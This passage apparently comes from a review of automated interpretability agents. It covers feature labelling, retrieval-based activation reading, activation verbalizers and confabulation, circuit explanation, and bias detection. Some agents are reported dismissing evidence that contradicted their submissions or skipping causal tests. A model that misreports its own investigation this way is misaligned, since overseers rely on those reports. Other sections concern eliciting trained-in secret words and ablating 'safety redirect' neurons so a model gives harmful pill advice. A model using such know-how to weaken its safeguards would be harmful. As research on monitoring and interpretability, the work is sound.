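A feature can score very well on selectivity and badly on rank. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature with perfect selectivity but a rank score of 3.97, which by the formula puts its average position about 49 times further down the list than that of the experts' feature. Its activations were weak, but adding it to the model's internal state still produced replies in good Portuguese, with a steering score of 88.8, compared with 85.0 for the experts' feature.

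Steering was the agents' weakest area overall. A judge model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in the output, and the score is the improvement over the better of two controls, multiplied by 25. Grok 4.6's score of 31.5 is therefore an average improvement of about 1.3 points, and the experts' 57.8 is about 2.3 points.

The agents are probably better at judging causal effects than this gap suggests. They could measure activations during the search but had no tool for steering, so they submitted features without seeing how those features changed the output. Some of the experts' features, by contrast, came from public presets that people use for steering. Letting agents steer before submitting would better test whether they can find features with strong effects.

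The search records give clearer evidence about how agents handle experiments. When looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about real cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.5. It correctly concluded that this candidate detects the letters "cat" and chose the experts' feature instead.

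On Portuguese, the same model wrote equally sensible tests but ignored the results. It compared a Portuguese sentence with Spanish and English translations, and submitted a feature that was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). Steering with that feature had no effect. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake on clinical symptoms. Its feature had an activation of 70.3 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this activation as negligible in its report. The feature was probably responding to the format of clinical documents.

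These errors resemble those in *Unsatz*, where agents often had enough data to find the right equations but still submitted wrong ones. Longer searches don't seem to prevent them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per search, and Opus 5 tested 80 candidate features. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score but wrote only 39 texts and tested 32 candidates.

Scores also don't show how agents trade breadth against precision. For property listings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a feature because it was slightly active on other kinds of advertisement, while Kimi K3 accepted it to cover more listings. The feature Kimi K3 chose steered the output more strongly but made more of the text incoherent or repetitive (52.5% compared with 32.5%). Which feature is better depends on whether the user wants to detect listings or produce them.

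### Retrieval compared with trained translators

The agents described so far label units or features already defined by the network or by a trained SAE. HARP, the agent in *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026), instead works directly on an activation vector, the full set of activations at one layer. Its main tool is a database of 26 million such vectors from about 3,900 documents, which stores each vector with the text around the token that produced it.

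Given a vector $a$, HARP searches for similar vectors and reads the texts that come with them. If most are about music, it averages their vectors to get a direction $u$ of length 1 for "music". It can also write contrasting texts and subtract their average, to make the direction more specific. It then removes that direction from the original vector:

$$a' = a - (u \cdot a)\,u$$

A new search with $a'$ should no longer return texts about music, and may instead return texts about a weaker concept, such as radio charts. If music still dominates the results, the direction was a poor match and HARP tries again. Unlike a written description alone, the direction $u$ can be tested on other texts or used for steering.

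Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP, which needs no training, with an SAE and with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). They ran several tests on versions of Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling texts with a concept from other texts (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, with only closely related texts as negatives (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
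| Finding a secret word that the model was trained not to say | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user's gender as assumed by the model | 94% | 91% | 72% |

AUC is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. HARP also listed more of the main concepts in a passage than the other two methods did. For steering, HARP's directions scored 0.20 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, compared with 0.02 for the SAE's features.

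According to the abstract, HARP outperforms both alternatives at finding secrets, but the oracle did better on the secret words. For that task, HARP made only one search and named the most common theme in the results, so its 73% result did not depend on repeated experiments. As Balasubramanian and Feizi argue, this result suggests that looking up similar activations accounts for most of the oracle's success.

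Some of the other comparisons favour HARP. In the detection tests, HARP checked every token and used the strongest match, while the oracle received one average over the whole text. HARP also did poorly on summaries of laws until the researchers added legal texts to its database, which had contained few. Being able to extend the database is an advantage, since an oracle or SAE would need retraining. But the improved result shows how HARP performs after someone has noticed what is missing, which may be hard for an unfamiliar model.

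HARP can only find concepts that correspond to one or a few directions, and would miss a computation spread across several layers. It also needs several calls to a language model for each question, while an oracle needs only one.

Other trained tools write a description without needing a question. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), for example, a small adapter converts an activation vector into inputs that a language model can process as if they were words. The language model then writes a description of the information in the vector.

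A *natural language autoencoder* learns to do this without examples of correct descriptions. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, it consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from the text. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

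where AR is the reconstructor. The idea is similar to an SAE, with a written description in place of a list of active features.

A text can help with reconstruction even if it is false. Suppose the vector comes from a sentence about a court case and the verbalizer writes that a judge is sentencing a thief. If "court" is enough for the reconstructor to make a good guess, the invented thief may not make the reconstruction any worse. Researchers call such inventions *confabulation*.

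*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies a limit of training on a single best guess. One description might fit vectors that are at either −1 or +1 along some direction, in equal numbers, while another fits a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average squared error, so training gives the verbalizer no reason to distinguish the two descriptions. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the full distribution of activations that fit a description. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it was about as useful as the original method, and confabulation grew less during training than with the original method.

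These tools are already in use despite such problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to reach. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An agent should probably treat a translated activation like a one-shot label, as a quick first hypothesis to test with new inputs and interventions.

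## Explaining the parts of a circuit

Researchers can learn little about how a network completes a whole task from a label for one feature. They need to know which components take part and what each one contributes. Programs can now find most of the components. Several agents built in 2026 start from a finished list of components and try to explain what each one does.

### Finding the components

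The best-known program for finding circuits is ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It treats the network as a graph in which components, such as attention heads, pass information to one another along connections. A person supplies prompts, counterfactual versions of them and a measure of how much the output changes. The program then works backwards from the output:

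1. Patch one connection with its value from the counterfactual prompt.
2. If the output hardly changes, delete the connection. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat for every other connection into the same component, then move to earlier components.

The connections that remain form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of the components that people had found by hand in earlier studies. Later programs estimate the importance of every connection from gradients, which takes much less computation than patching each one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph neural network on many combinations of model and task, so that it doesn't treat each combination as a separate problem.

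The size of a circuit depends on what the researcher asks for. In one example from *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), 53 of a network's 46,080 components carried a prediction, removing 13 of them eliminated the prediction, and a set of 8 was enough to produce it. These counts are upper bounds, because a better search might find smaller sets.

None of these programs identifies what a component does. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, people usually work that out by guessing each component's role, testing the guess and revising it if the test fails. An interpretability agent does something similar with a single neuron, but the explanation of a circuit component also has to fit the other parts of the circuit.

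### How GPT-2 completes "Mary and John"

The usual test case is the GPT-2 Small circuit from the patching experiments, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The network has to notice that "John" appears twice and give the other name. A head *attends* to a word when it takes information from that word's position. The published explanation divides the main heads into six groups:

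| Group | Heads | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, another sign that the name is repeated |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from both mentions of "John" |
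| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to avoid overconfidence |

That makes 18 of the circuit's 26 heads, leaving out the backups.

### An agent that studies one head at a time

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to write explanations like those in the table. The agent receives 20 prompts for the task, one component and the word position to study. It has four tools. One lists the position of each token in a prompt, and another shows how strongly a head attends to each earlier token. A third does activation patching, on pairs of prompts that the agent can write itself. The last is the *logit lens*, which shows what the network would predict from an internal state $h$ alone:

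$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$$

LN rescales the state, and $W_U$ is the matrix the network uses at its last step to score every possible next token. The agent applies the lens to a head's output to find which tokens that head promotes.

The agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round it interprets the latest results, writes several hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, giving a reason for each. Its instructions require at least some patching, so that it can't rely on attention patterns alone. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

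In one published run, the agent studied head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), a name mover. In the first prompt, Gregory is giving something and the head puts 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph". The logit lens shows that the head strongly promotes the name it attends to. The agent wrote five hypotheses, including that the head attends to the person who isn't acting, and that it simply attends to whichever name comes first in "X and Y".

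To separate these two hypotheses, the agent needed sentences in which the acting person comes first. It planned a test of name order, but used sentences such as "Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to", where the acting person still comes second. Its test of other verbs happened to include a suitable sentence, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", where Sarah is acting and the other person, Michael, comes second.

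The agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the human recipient of an action. It also found that the head responds differently when the sentence is about companies, a limit missing from the published description of its role. But the agent then claimed that the head carries information about position rather than specific names, because patching didn't transfer a name. That claim is hard to reconcile with the agent's own logit-lens results, where the head promoted a specific name, often with a probability above 0.9.

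After the agent has described every component, Claude groups the components by function, using only the written descriptions and the evidence in them.

### Measuring agreement with experts

Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses:

| Task and answer | Network | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" → "Mary" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
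| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → a number above 32 | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| "The Chief Executive Officer", then "CE" → "O" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| A list of coloured objects, then "What color is the pencil?" → "blue" | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| "The apple is in Box F", other boxes, then "Box F contains the" → "apple" | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

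(MLP layers, unlike heads, process each word position separately.)

They used three measures of agreement. For *component functionality accuracy*, a judge model, GPT-5, reads the agent's description of each component and picks the published group description that best matches it. The score is the share of components for which GPT-5 picks the right group.

*Cluster functionality accuracy* does the same with the agent's groups. The judge matches each of the $m$ groups to a published one. If $r_j$ of the $n_j$ components in the agent's group $j$ really belong to the published group that the judge picked, then

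$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

Suppose the agent puts the three name movers and one negative name mover in a group called "heads that copy the recipient". If the judge matches this to "name mover", the group scores 3/4. Each group counts equally, whatever its size.

*Component assignment accuracy* is the share of components that the agent puts in the right group, regardless of the descriptions. A program calculates it by pairing the agent's groups with the published ones in the way that gives the most matches.

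High component assignment accuracy can be easy to achieve. In the task about years, all eight heads form one published group and all four MLP layers form the other, so a system that sorted the components by type, without running an experiment, would score 100%. Claude also groups the components at each word position separately, which reveals part of the answer. For example, this separates the two previous-token heads in GPT-2 from the rest, because they are the only ones in the table that work at the word after the first "John".

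The one-shot baseline used the same Claude model. It read results from all the tools on ten prompts, with ten counterfactual prompts chosen at random for the patching, and explained each component in a single pass. Across three runs per task, both systems came fairly close to the experts but didn't match them consistently, and the agent had no overall advantage. One likely reason is that the agent's starting material already included most of what the baseline read. If a head's role is clear from its attention on ten prompts, 14 more tool calls can't add much to a score that only measures whether the head was put in the right group.

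### When the published explanation is doubtful

A low score doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. The published analysis describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't show this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

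This means that "previous-token head" is a poor description of what the head usually does, though it doesn't refute the published label, which was only about one task. An agent that avoided the phrase would have lost marks for doing so.

The box task has a larger problem. The published analysis labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of them, and one head did so in 2%. For five heads, the logit lens's top prediction was a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time.

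The patching results fit the label better. Replacing a head's output seldom raised the probability of the correct answer, so few of these heads were lowering it. Perhaps the 40 heads fetch the right object as a group, though many of them do it badly alone. If so, the published description is reasonable for the group but misleading for the individual heads the agent had to describe.

Agreement with experts also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. The agent checked whether head 9.9 responds to other verbs and to companies, which the one-shot system couldn't do, but the score doesn't count these checks. A careless investigation that labels the head a "name mover" gets the same score.

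Khan and colleagues measured how often this happens when an agent is free to choose its own method. They gave Claude Code 31 of their compiled circuits and compared it with HYVE, whose fixed steps require a causal test. Both identified the overall task in about 77% of cases. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it only observed activations, and in four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. The final answers alone would not have revealed this. MechEvalAgent, which reads and reruns an agent's code, is one way to catch it.

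### Reciting the circuit from memory

The most serious problem is that the backbone may have memorized the answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, with no tools or web access, about the "Mary and John" circuit. It listed the heads by layer and number and gave the correct role for 16 of the 18 in the published table. It left out the two negative name movers and added two wrong entries to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

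There was little sign of this in the runs. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, although one from the one-shot system did use "name mover". The explanations were also not perfect, though one might expect them to be if the model could recite the answer. A researcher who looked only at the transcripts could easily have concluded that the agent worked everything out itself.

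Guessing is harder to rule out than recall. Claude said it didn't recognise the box circuit, and it could not name any of the heads. It still described a plausible mechanism close to the published account, in which early heads link objects to boxes and later heads look up the box in question and copy its object. Such a simple task has few possible solutions, so a model that has read other circuit papers can guess much of the mechanism without data.

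### What adding noise can show

To find out whether the systems used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They mixed each tool's result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

The result is intact at $\alpha = 0$ and entirely scrambled at $\alpha = 1$. Both systems did almost as well with moderate noise as with none, but much worse once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. If Claude were reciting from memory, the noise should have made little difference.

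The drop shows that memory alone did not produce the explanations. Moderate noise did little harm, perhaps because Claude was relying on memory, or perhaps because it could still find the pattern despite the noise. For example, a head might put 0.81 of its attention on the right name and almost none elsewhere. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the right name and a random word each get about 0.41. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the right name gets 0.24 and the random word 0.57, so in any one prompt the random word looks more important. But if each prompt has its own shuffle, the random word changes every time and the right name doesn't, so a careful reader of ten prompts could still find the pattern.

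The experiment also can't show how much the agent relies on memory when the results are intact, because the results then agree with what it remembers. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may follow scrambled results even when it remembers the right answer.

Renumbering the heads within each layer would be a simple extra control. It leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, because the network adds the outputs of those heads. An agent that had memorised "head 9.9 is a name mover" would then be wrong, while one that relied on experiments would do as well as before. An agent could still make informed guesses about which roles the circuit needs.

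### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't require a published explanation. Exchanging the weights of two heads should leave the network's output almost unchanged if the heads do the same job, but disrupt it if they do different jobs.

An attention head has two parts. The KQ part (its key and query weights) determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV part (its value and output weights) determines what information the head passes on. The researchers swap each part separately and compare the network's next-token probabilities before the swap, $P$, with those after it, $Q$. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

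$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so JSD is zero if the swap changes nothing. The distance between two heads averages the two swaps:

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

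With these distances, measured on 40 examples per task, they can score any grouping of the heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's *silhouette score* is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head that is 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. Averaged over all heads, the results were:

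| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random groups on every task, and the experts did at least as well as either system. The agent beat the one-shot system on two tasks and did worse on three, mostly by less than the variation between runs, so this score doesn't show an advantage for the agent either. Some runs were much better than the average. Each system's best acronym grouping scored 0.30, almost twice the experts' score, though with only eight heads a lucky grouping is fairly likely.

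The experts' score of 0.02 for coloured objects means that either the published groups don't reflect real differences in function or swapping fails to detect those differences. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the experts' groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the GPT-2 version of "Mary and John" and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other tasks, but only 0.03 for Pythia. A researcher could therefore run an agent several times and keep the grouping with the highest score, which might also be the most accurate.

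Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, and it works only for attention heads. That is probably why the task about years is missing, as it has only one published group left without its MLP layers. The method also tests the groups but not their descriptions, so an agent that sorted every head correctly would get a perfect score even if all its descriptions were wrong.

The distance may also be small between heads that are unimportant but not similar. If two heads barely affect the output, or if backup heads compensate for the swap, swapping them changes little even when their functions are unrelated. And because the formula averages the KQ and OV swaps, it may understate some differences. For example, name movers and negative name movers attend to the same names but push the output in opposite directions, so only the OV swap should separate them clearly.

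### Circuits the model can't have read about

The more direct answer to memorisation is to use circuits with no published explanation. Khan and colleagues did this with the 84 compiled networks in their benchmark, and left out the two versions of "Mary and John" in the collection they started from. They also removed parts of HYVE to see which ones mattered. The table gives the share of circuits whose overall task the agent identified:

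| Backbone | Full agent | No causal tests | No observation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Experiments helped every backbone, and helped the two best ones a lot. This doesn't contradict the tie that Haklay and colleagues found. Their one-shot system still had experimental results to read, whereas HYVE lost some of its evidence when Khan and colleagues removed a stage. The two studies suggest that an agent needs evidence from the network, but don't show whether it needs to choose that evidence itself.

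HYVE made most of its mistakes after proposing a hypothesis. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger backbones almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but their tests were often too weak. For example, in the circuit that computes the fraction of x's, one head averages over all the earlier letters, but the agent wrote that it attends mainly to the x's. The agent planned to ablate the head and see whether the fraction came out wrong. That would show that the head is needed, but it couldn't distinguish the two descriptions, because the fraction would come out wrong under either.

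In a better run, the agent studied Llama-3-8B's circuit for adding three numbers, which was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models tested. One head attends to the third number, so the agent guessed that this head was a main route for that number. Ablating the head had no effect, so the agent rejected its guess and proposed that the head was a backup. It then ablated the head together with two others that carry the same number. Accuracy fell much further than when only the other two were ablated, as the new hypothesis predicted. This kind of test works only until newer models are trained on the published circuit, which may well have happened already in this case.

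### Describing attribution graphs

Other systems work on *attribution graphs*, which map the neurons or features behind a single output and how they affect one another. A graph can have hundreds of nodes, and a researcher may need one or two hours to sort them into groups with a common role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the whole process with a fixed pipeline, so it isn't an agent. They estimate the importance of a neuron with activation $m$ as

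$$m \times \frac{\partial\,\text{target}}{\partial m}$$

where the target is the sum of the network's scores for its top five predictions. The product approximates how much the target would fall if the neuron were zero. ADAG then groups neurons that depend on similar input words and have similar effects on the output, and language models describe each group.

Arora and colleagues first checked ADAG on a well-known circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first identifying Texas. Switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas", as the label suggests. For hand-picked groups, the automatic descriptions predicted input effects about as well as an expert's descriptions did, and output effects better (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.65). But the automatic score used the best of 20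 attempts, which favours ADAG in this comparison.

They then studied a circuit that nobody had explained. One prompt, from a user in a hurry who complains about "ridiculous" advice, sometimes makes the same model give dangerous advice about pills. The pipeline took the neurons behind the model's replies to about 150 versions of the prompt and sorted them into 20 groups. Normally 28% of replies to the original prompt were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%. Doubling the activity of a group of 23 neurons that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%, and switching that group off lowered it to 12%.

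The interventions raised the share of incoherent replies from about 5% to as much as 21%, and with 20 groups to try, some large effects were likely by chance. The pattern across different versions of the prompt is better evidence. In versions where the "safety redirect" group contributed more, the model gave harmful advice less often (a correlation of −0.70).

The labels could still be misleadingly narrow. Switching off a group of neurons labelled "urgent medication reminders" stopped harmful advice completely, but Arora and colleagues think these neurons are responsible for following instructions in general.

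*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. GPT-5 mini reads a description of each feature and sorts the features into groups, which costs 5 to 60 cents per graph. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate place. GPT-5 mini also sees the question, so it could have guessed that there should be a group for "Texas". But strengthening the groups it found made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely, which a guess alone would not explain.

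Patel and colleagues also ran the method on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, for which there was no published circuit to help. A second model picked ten graphs for people to read, and two were interesting. In one, the network completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence doesn't mention water, and the network went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis and didn't report an intervention to test it. Their method also ignores where each feature sits in the network and how features affect each other. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

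An agent could follow those connections step by step. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues describe a group of agents that does this to answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The group did as well as or better than specialised methods on three tasks. Those methods didn't use attribution graphs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the graph helped and how much the agents' exploration of it did.

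## Finding biases, spurious features and hidden behaviours

An agent can find out whether a prediction depends on a spurious feature by changing the input and observing how the network's output changes, without first identifying a circuit. MAIA ran experiments of this kind on two image classifiers, one with a known flaw and one whose biases were not known in advance. Later agents have looked for biases in widely used vision models and for behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into language models.

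### Dogs and their backgrounds

Spawrious is a collection of generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed appears against a particular background in the training pictures, and the pairings change in the test pictures. If the training pictures show corgis on beaches, for example, a network can do well on them by learning to recognise beaches. It will then make mistakes when a test picture shows a bulldog on a beach.

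*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* describes an attempt to repair such a network, a small classifier called ResNet-18 that got 73.1% of the test pictures right. Of the 512 neurons in its last layer, some presumably respond to a breed in any setting, and others to a background. A new classifier that reads only the breed neurons should rely little on the background, even if trained on the same misleading pictures.

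To find the breed neurons, the designers first fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations. They chose the weights $W$ to minimise

$$\text{loss}(W) + \lambda \|W\|_1$$

As in an SAE, the penalty sets many values to exactly zero. The designers adjusted $\lambda$ until 50 neurons had nonzero weights. MAIA investigated each of the 50, often by generating pictures of all four breeds in several settings, and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of setting. The designers then trained another logistic regression on those 22 neurons, still on misleading pictures but without the penalty.

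| Neurons in the final classifier | Number | Balanced pictures needed? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the original network) | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| Chosen by the penalty | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| Chosen by a stronger penalty | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| Chosen from MILAN's reading of exemplars | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's reading of exemplars | 23 | No | 0.690 |
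| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| Chosen by the penalty | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| Chosen by a stronger penalty | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

Part of the improvement came from using fewer neurons, since going from 512 to 50 raised accuracy by 0.048 before MAIA did anything. But cutting the 50 to 22 without MAIA lowered accuracy, whether the designers picked the 22 at random or with a stronger penalty. The improvement therefore also depended on which neurons MAIA chose.

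The most informative control used GPT-4V, which is also MAIA's backbone, to judge the neurons from exemplars alone. It did about as well as random choice. The exemplars came from the misleading pictures, so a corgi neuron and a beach neuron could have nearly the same ones. MAIA could generate a corgi in the snow to tell them apart. This comparison is better evidence for the value of experiments than most of the comparisons on neuron labels, where the backbones often differed.

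Some of the differences are probably due to luck, however. The original MILAN is a much weaker model than GPT-4V and saw only exemplars, yet its choice of neurons scored 0.786. The designers report a spread of ±0.05 across 100 random sets of 22 neurons. If that is a standard deviation, MAIA's result is 2.6 standard deviations above the random average and MILAN's is 1.6. Repeating MAIA's selection several times would show how much its result varies.

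In a balanced set of pictures, every breed appears equally often with every background. With such pictures, the designers could choose 22 neurons that gave an accuracy of 0.865, an improvement of 0.134. MAIA achieved about four-fifths of that improvement (0.106) without seeing any balanced pictures. This could be useful in practice, because nobody can collect a balanced set without first knowing which feature is spurious.

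MAIA had some help, though. Its instructions didn't specify which breed went with which background, but they listed the five settings and suggested testing background features, so whoever wrote them already suspected the backgrounds. MAIA also generated its test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the pictures in Spawrious came from version 1.4. Its images therefore resembled the network's training data more closely than they would for a classifier trained on photographs.

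### An open search for class biases

In the other task, MAIA looked for biases in ResNet-152, measuring the probability of an image class instead of a unit's activation. The designers named a class and asked MAIA to find settings in which the probability is unusually low even though the object is present, or signs that the network prefers one subset of the class. For example, a user might ask in which settings the classifier fails to recognise Labradors.

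The prompt suggested a few kinds of bias, including gender, ethnicity, context and breed, and left the rest to MAIA. For some classes MAIA reported a preference, while for others, such as flagpoles, it reported that the network behaved the same way on everything MAIA tried. The flagpole result is mildly reassuring, because the prompt told the agent to reveal biases and could have led it to invent one.

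The designers call this experiment exploratory and say it found only broad categories of failure. They give examples but no success rate, so it is hard to tell how many of the reported biases are real. Measuring this requires networks with known biases and a way for the agent to test its conclusions, both of which SAIA's designers built.

### How SAIA tests its own conclusion

SAIA investigates any vision model that gives an image a score for some concept, such as "vase". It looks for an attribute that changes the score while the vase stays in the picture. Its backbone is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the cases that Li and colleagues describe, a teddy bear detector, shows how its experiments and its final check fit together:

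1. SAIA runs experiments until it reaches a conclusion, in this case that the detector prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
2. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images should contain a teddy bear, but only the first ten should have an educational setting.
3. If the detector's average scores for the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA stops and reports its conclusion.
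4. If they aren't, SAIA compares the 20 images with ten high-scoring photographs, looks for what all the high-scoring images have in common, and starts a new round of experiments.

Here the detector gave its highest scores to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, whether or not the setting was educational. SAIA narrowed its hypothesis to match.

Both sets contain the object, which makes this test harder than the one used for MAIA's labels, where the neutral image could be a field of flowers. A conclusion such as "the detector responds to teddy bears" would fail because it gives no reason to expect one set to score higher than the other. The instructions for step 4 also attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the model more willing to criticise it.

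If no conclusion passes within ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that came closest, so users should check whether the final answer passed. Ten rounds cost about \$3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

### 130 detectors with known biases

To measure SAIA's accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors that each depend on a known attribute. They made each one by combining an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute, without training a new network. The bias therefore comes from a rule rather than learned weights, as in MAIA's synthetic neurons.

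| Attribute | Kinds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5 | A bus detector that prefers red buses |
| Material | 2 | A vase detector that prefers ceramic |
| Setting | 6 | A bird detector that prefers beaches |
| State | 1 | A keyboard detector that prefers keyboards in use |
| Gender | 2 | An apron detector that prefers aprons on women |
| Age | 2 | A glasses detector that prefers older wearers |

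There are 18 kinds of dependency in total. About 30 of the detectors reverse a common association, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. An agent that reports stereotypes without testing them would get these detectors wrong.

A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the dependency, but the definition in the text is ambiguous. Li and colleagues write that when the attribute is missing, the score is "discounted by a multiplication factor of α", and also that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependency. If the rule multiplied the score by $\alpha$, the second statement would be false, since $\alpha = 0.9$ would leave 90% of the score in place. The definition that fits their results is

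$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a low random score} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

where $O(x)$ is the object detector's score for image $x$. Suppose a bird detector prefers beaches and gives a bird on a beach 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a similar bird in a city gets 0.08, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it gets 0.40. The appendix adds to the confusion by describing $\alpha = 1$ as "no discount", although it also reports that accuracy collapses when $\alpha$ rises above 0.5. Under the formula above, no discount would be $\alpha = 0$.

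### How well SAIA did

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a one-shot method that reads exemplars as MILAN does, a MAIA-style agent without the final check, and the best of ten such agents. They also scored the correct descriptions to show the highest score a method could be expected to reach.

The main measure is a predictiveness score. A language model uses the description to write prompts for ten images that the detector should score high and ten that it should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of these 20 images on which the detector responds as predicted, so guessing gives 0.5. SAIA's average rose over the rounds towards that of the correct descriptions, and finished above the averages of all three alternatives for both $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

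This measure is very close to the check that SAIA repeats until it passes, so some improvement was to be expected. The comparison with the best of ten agents is fairer, because Li and colleagues picked that agent using the same score.

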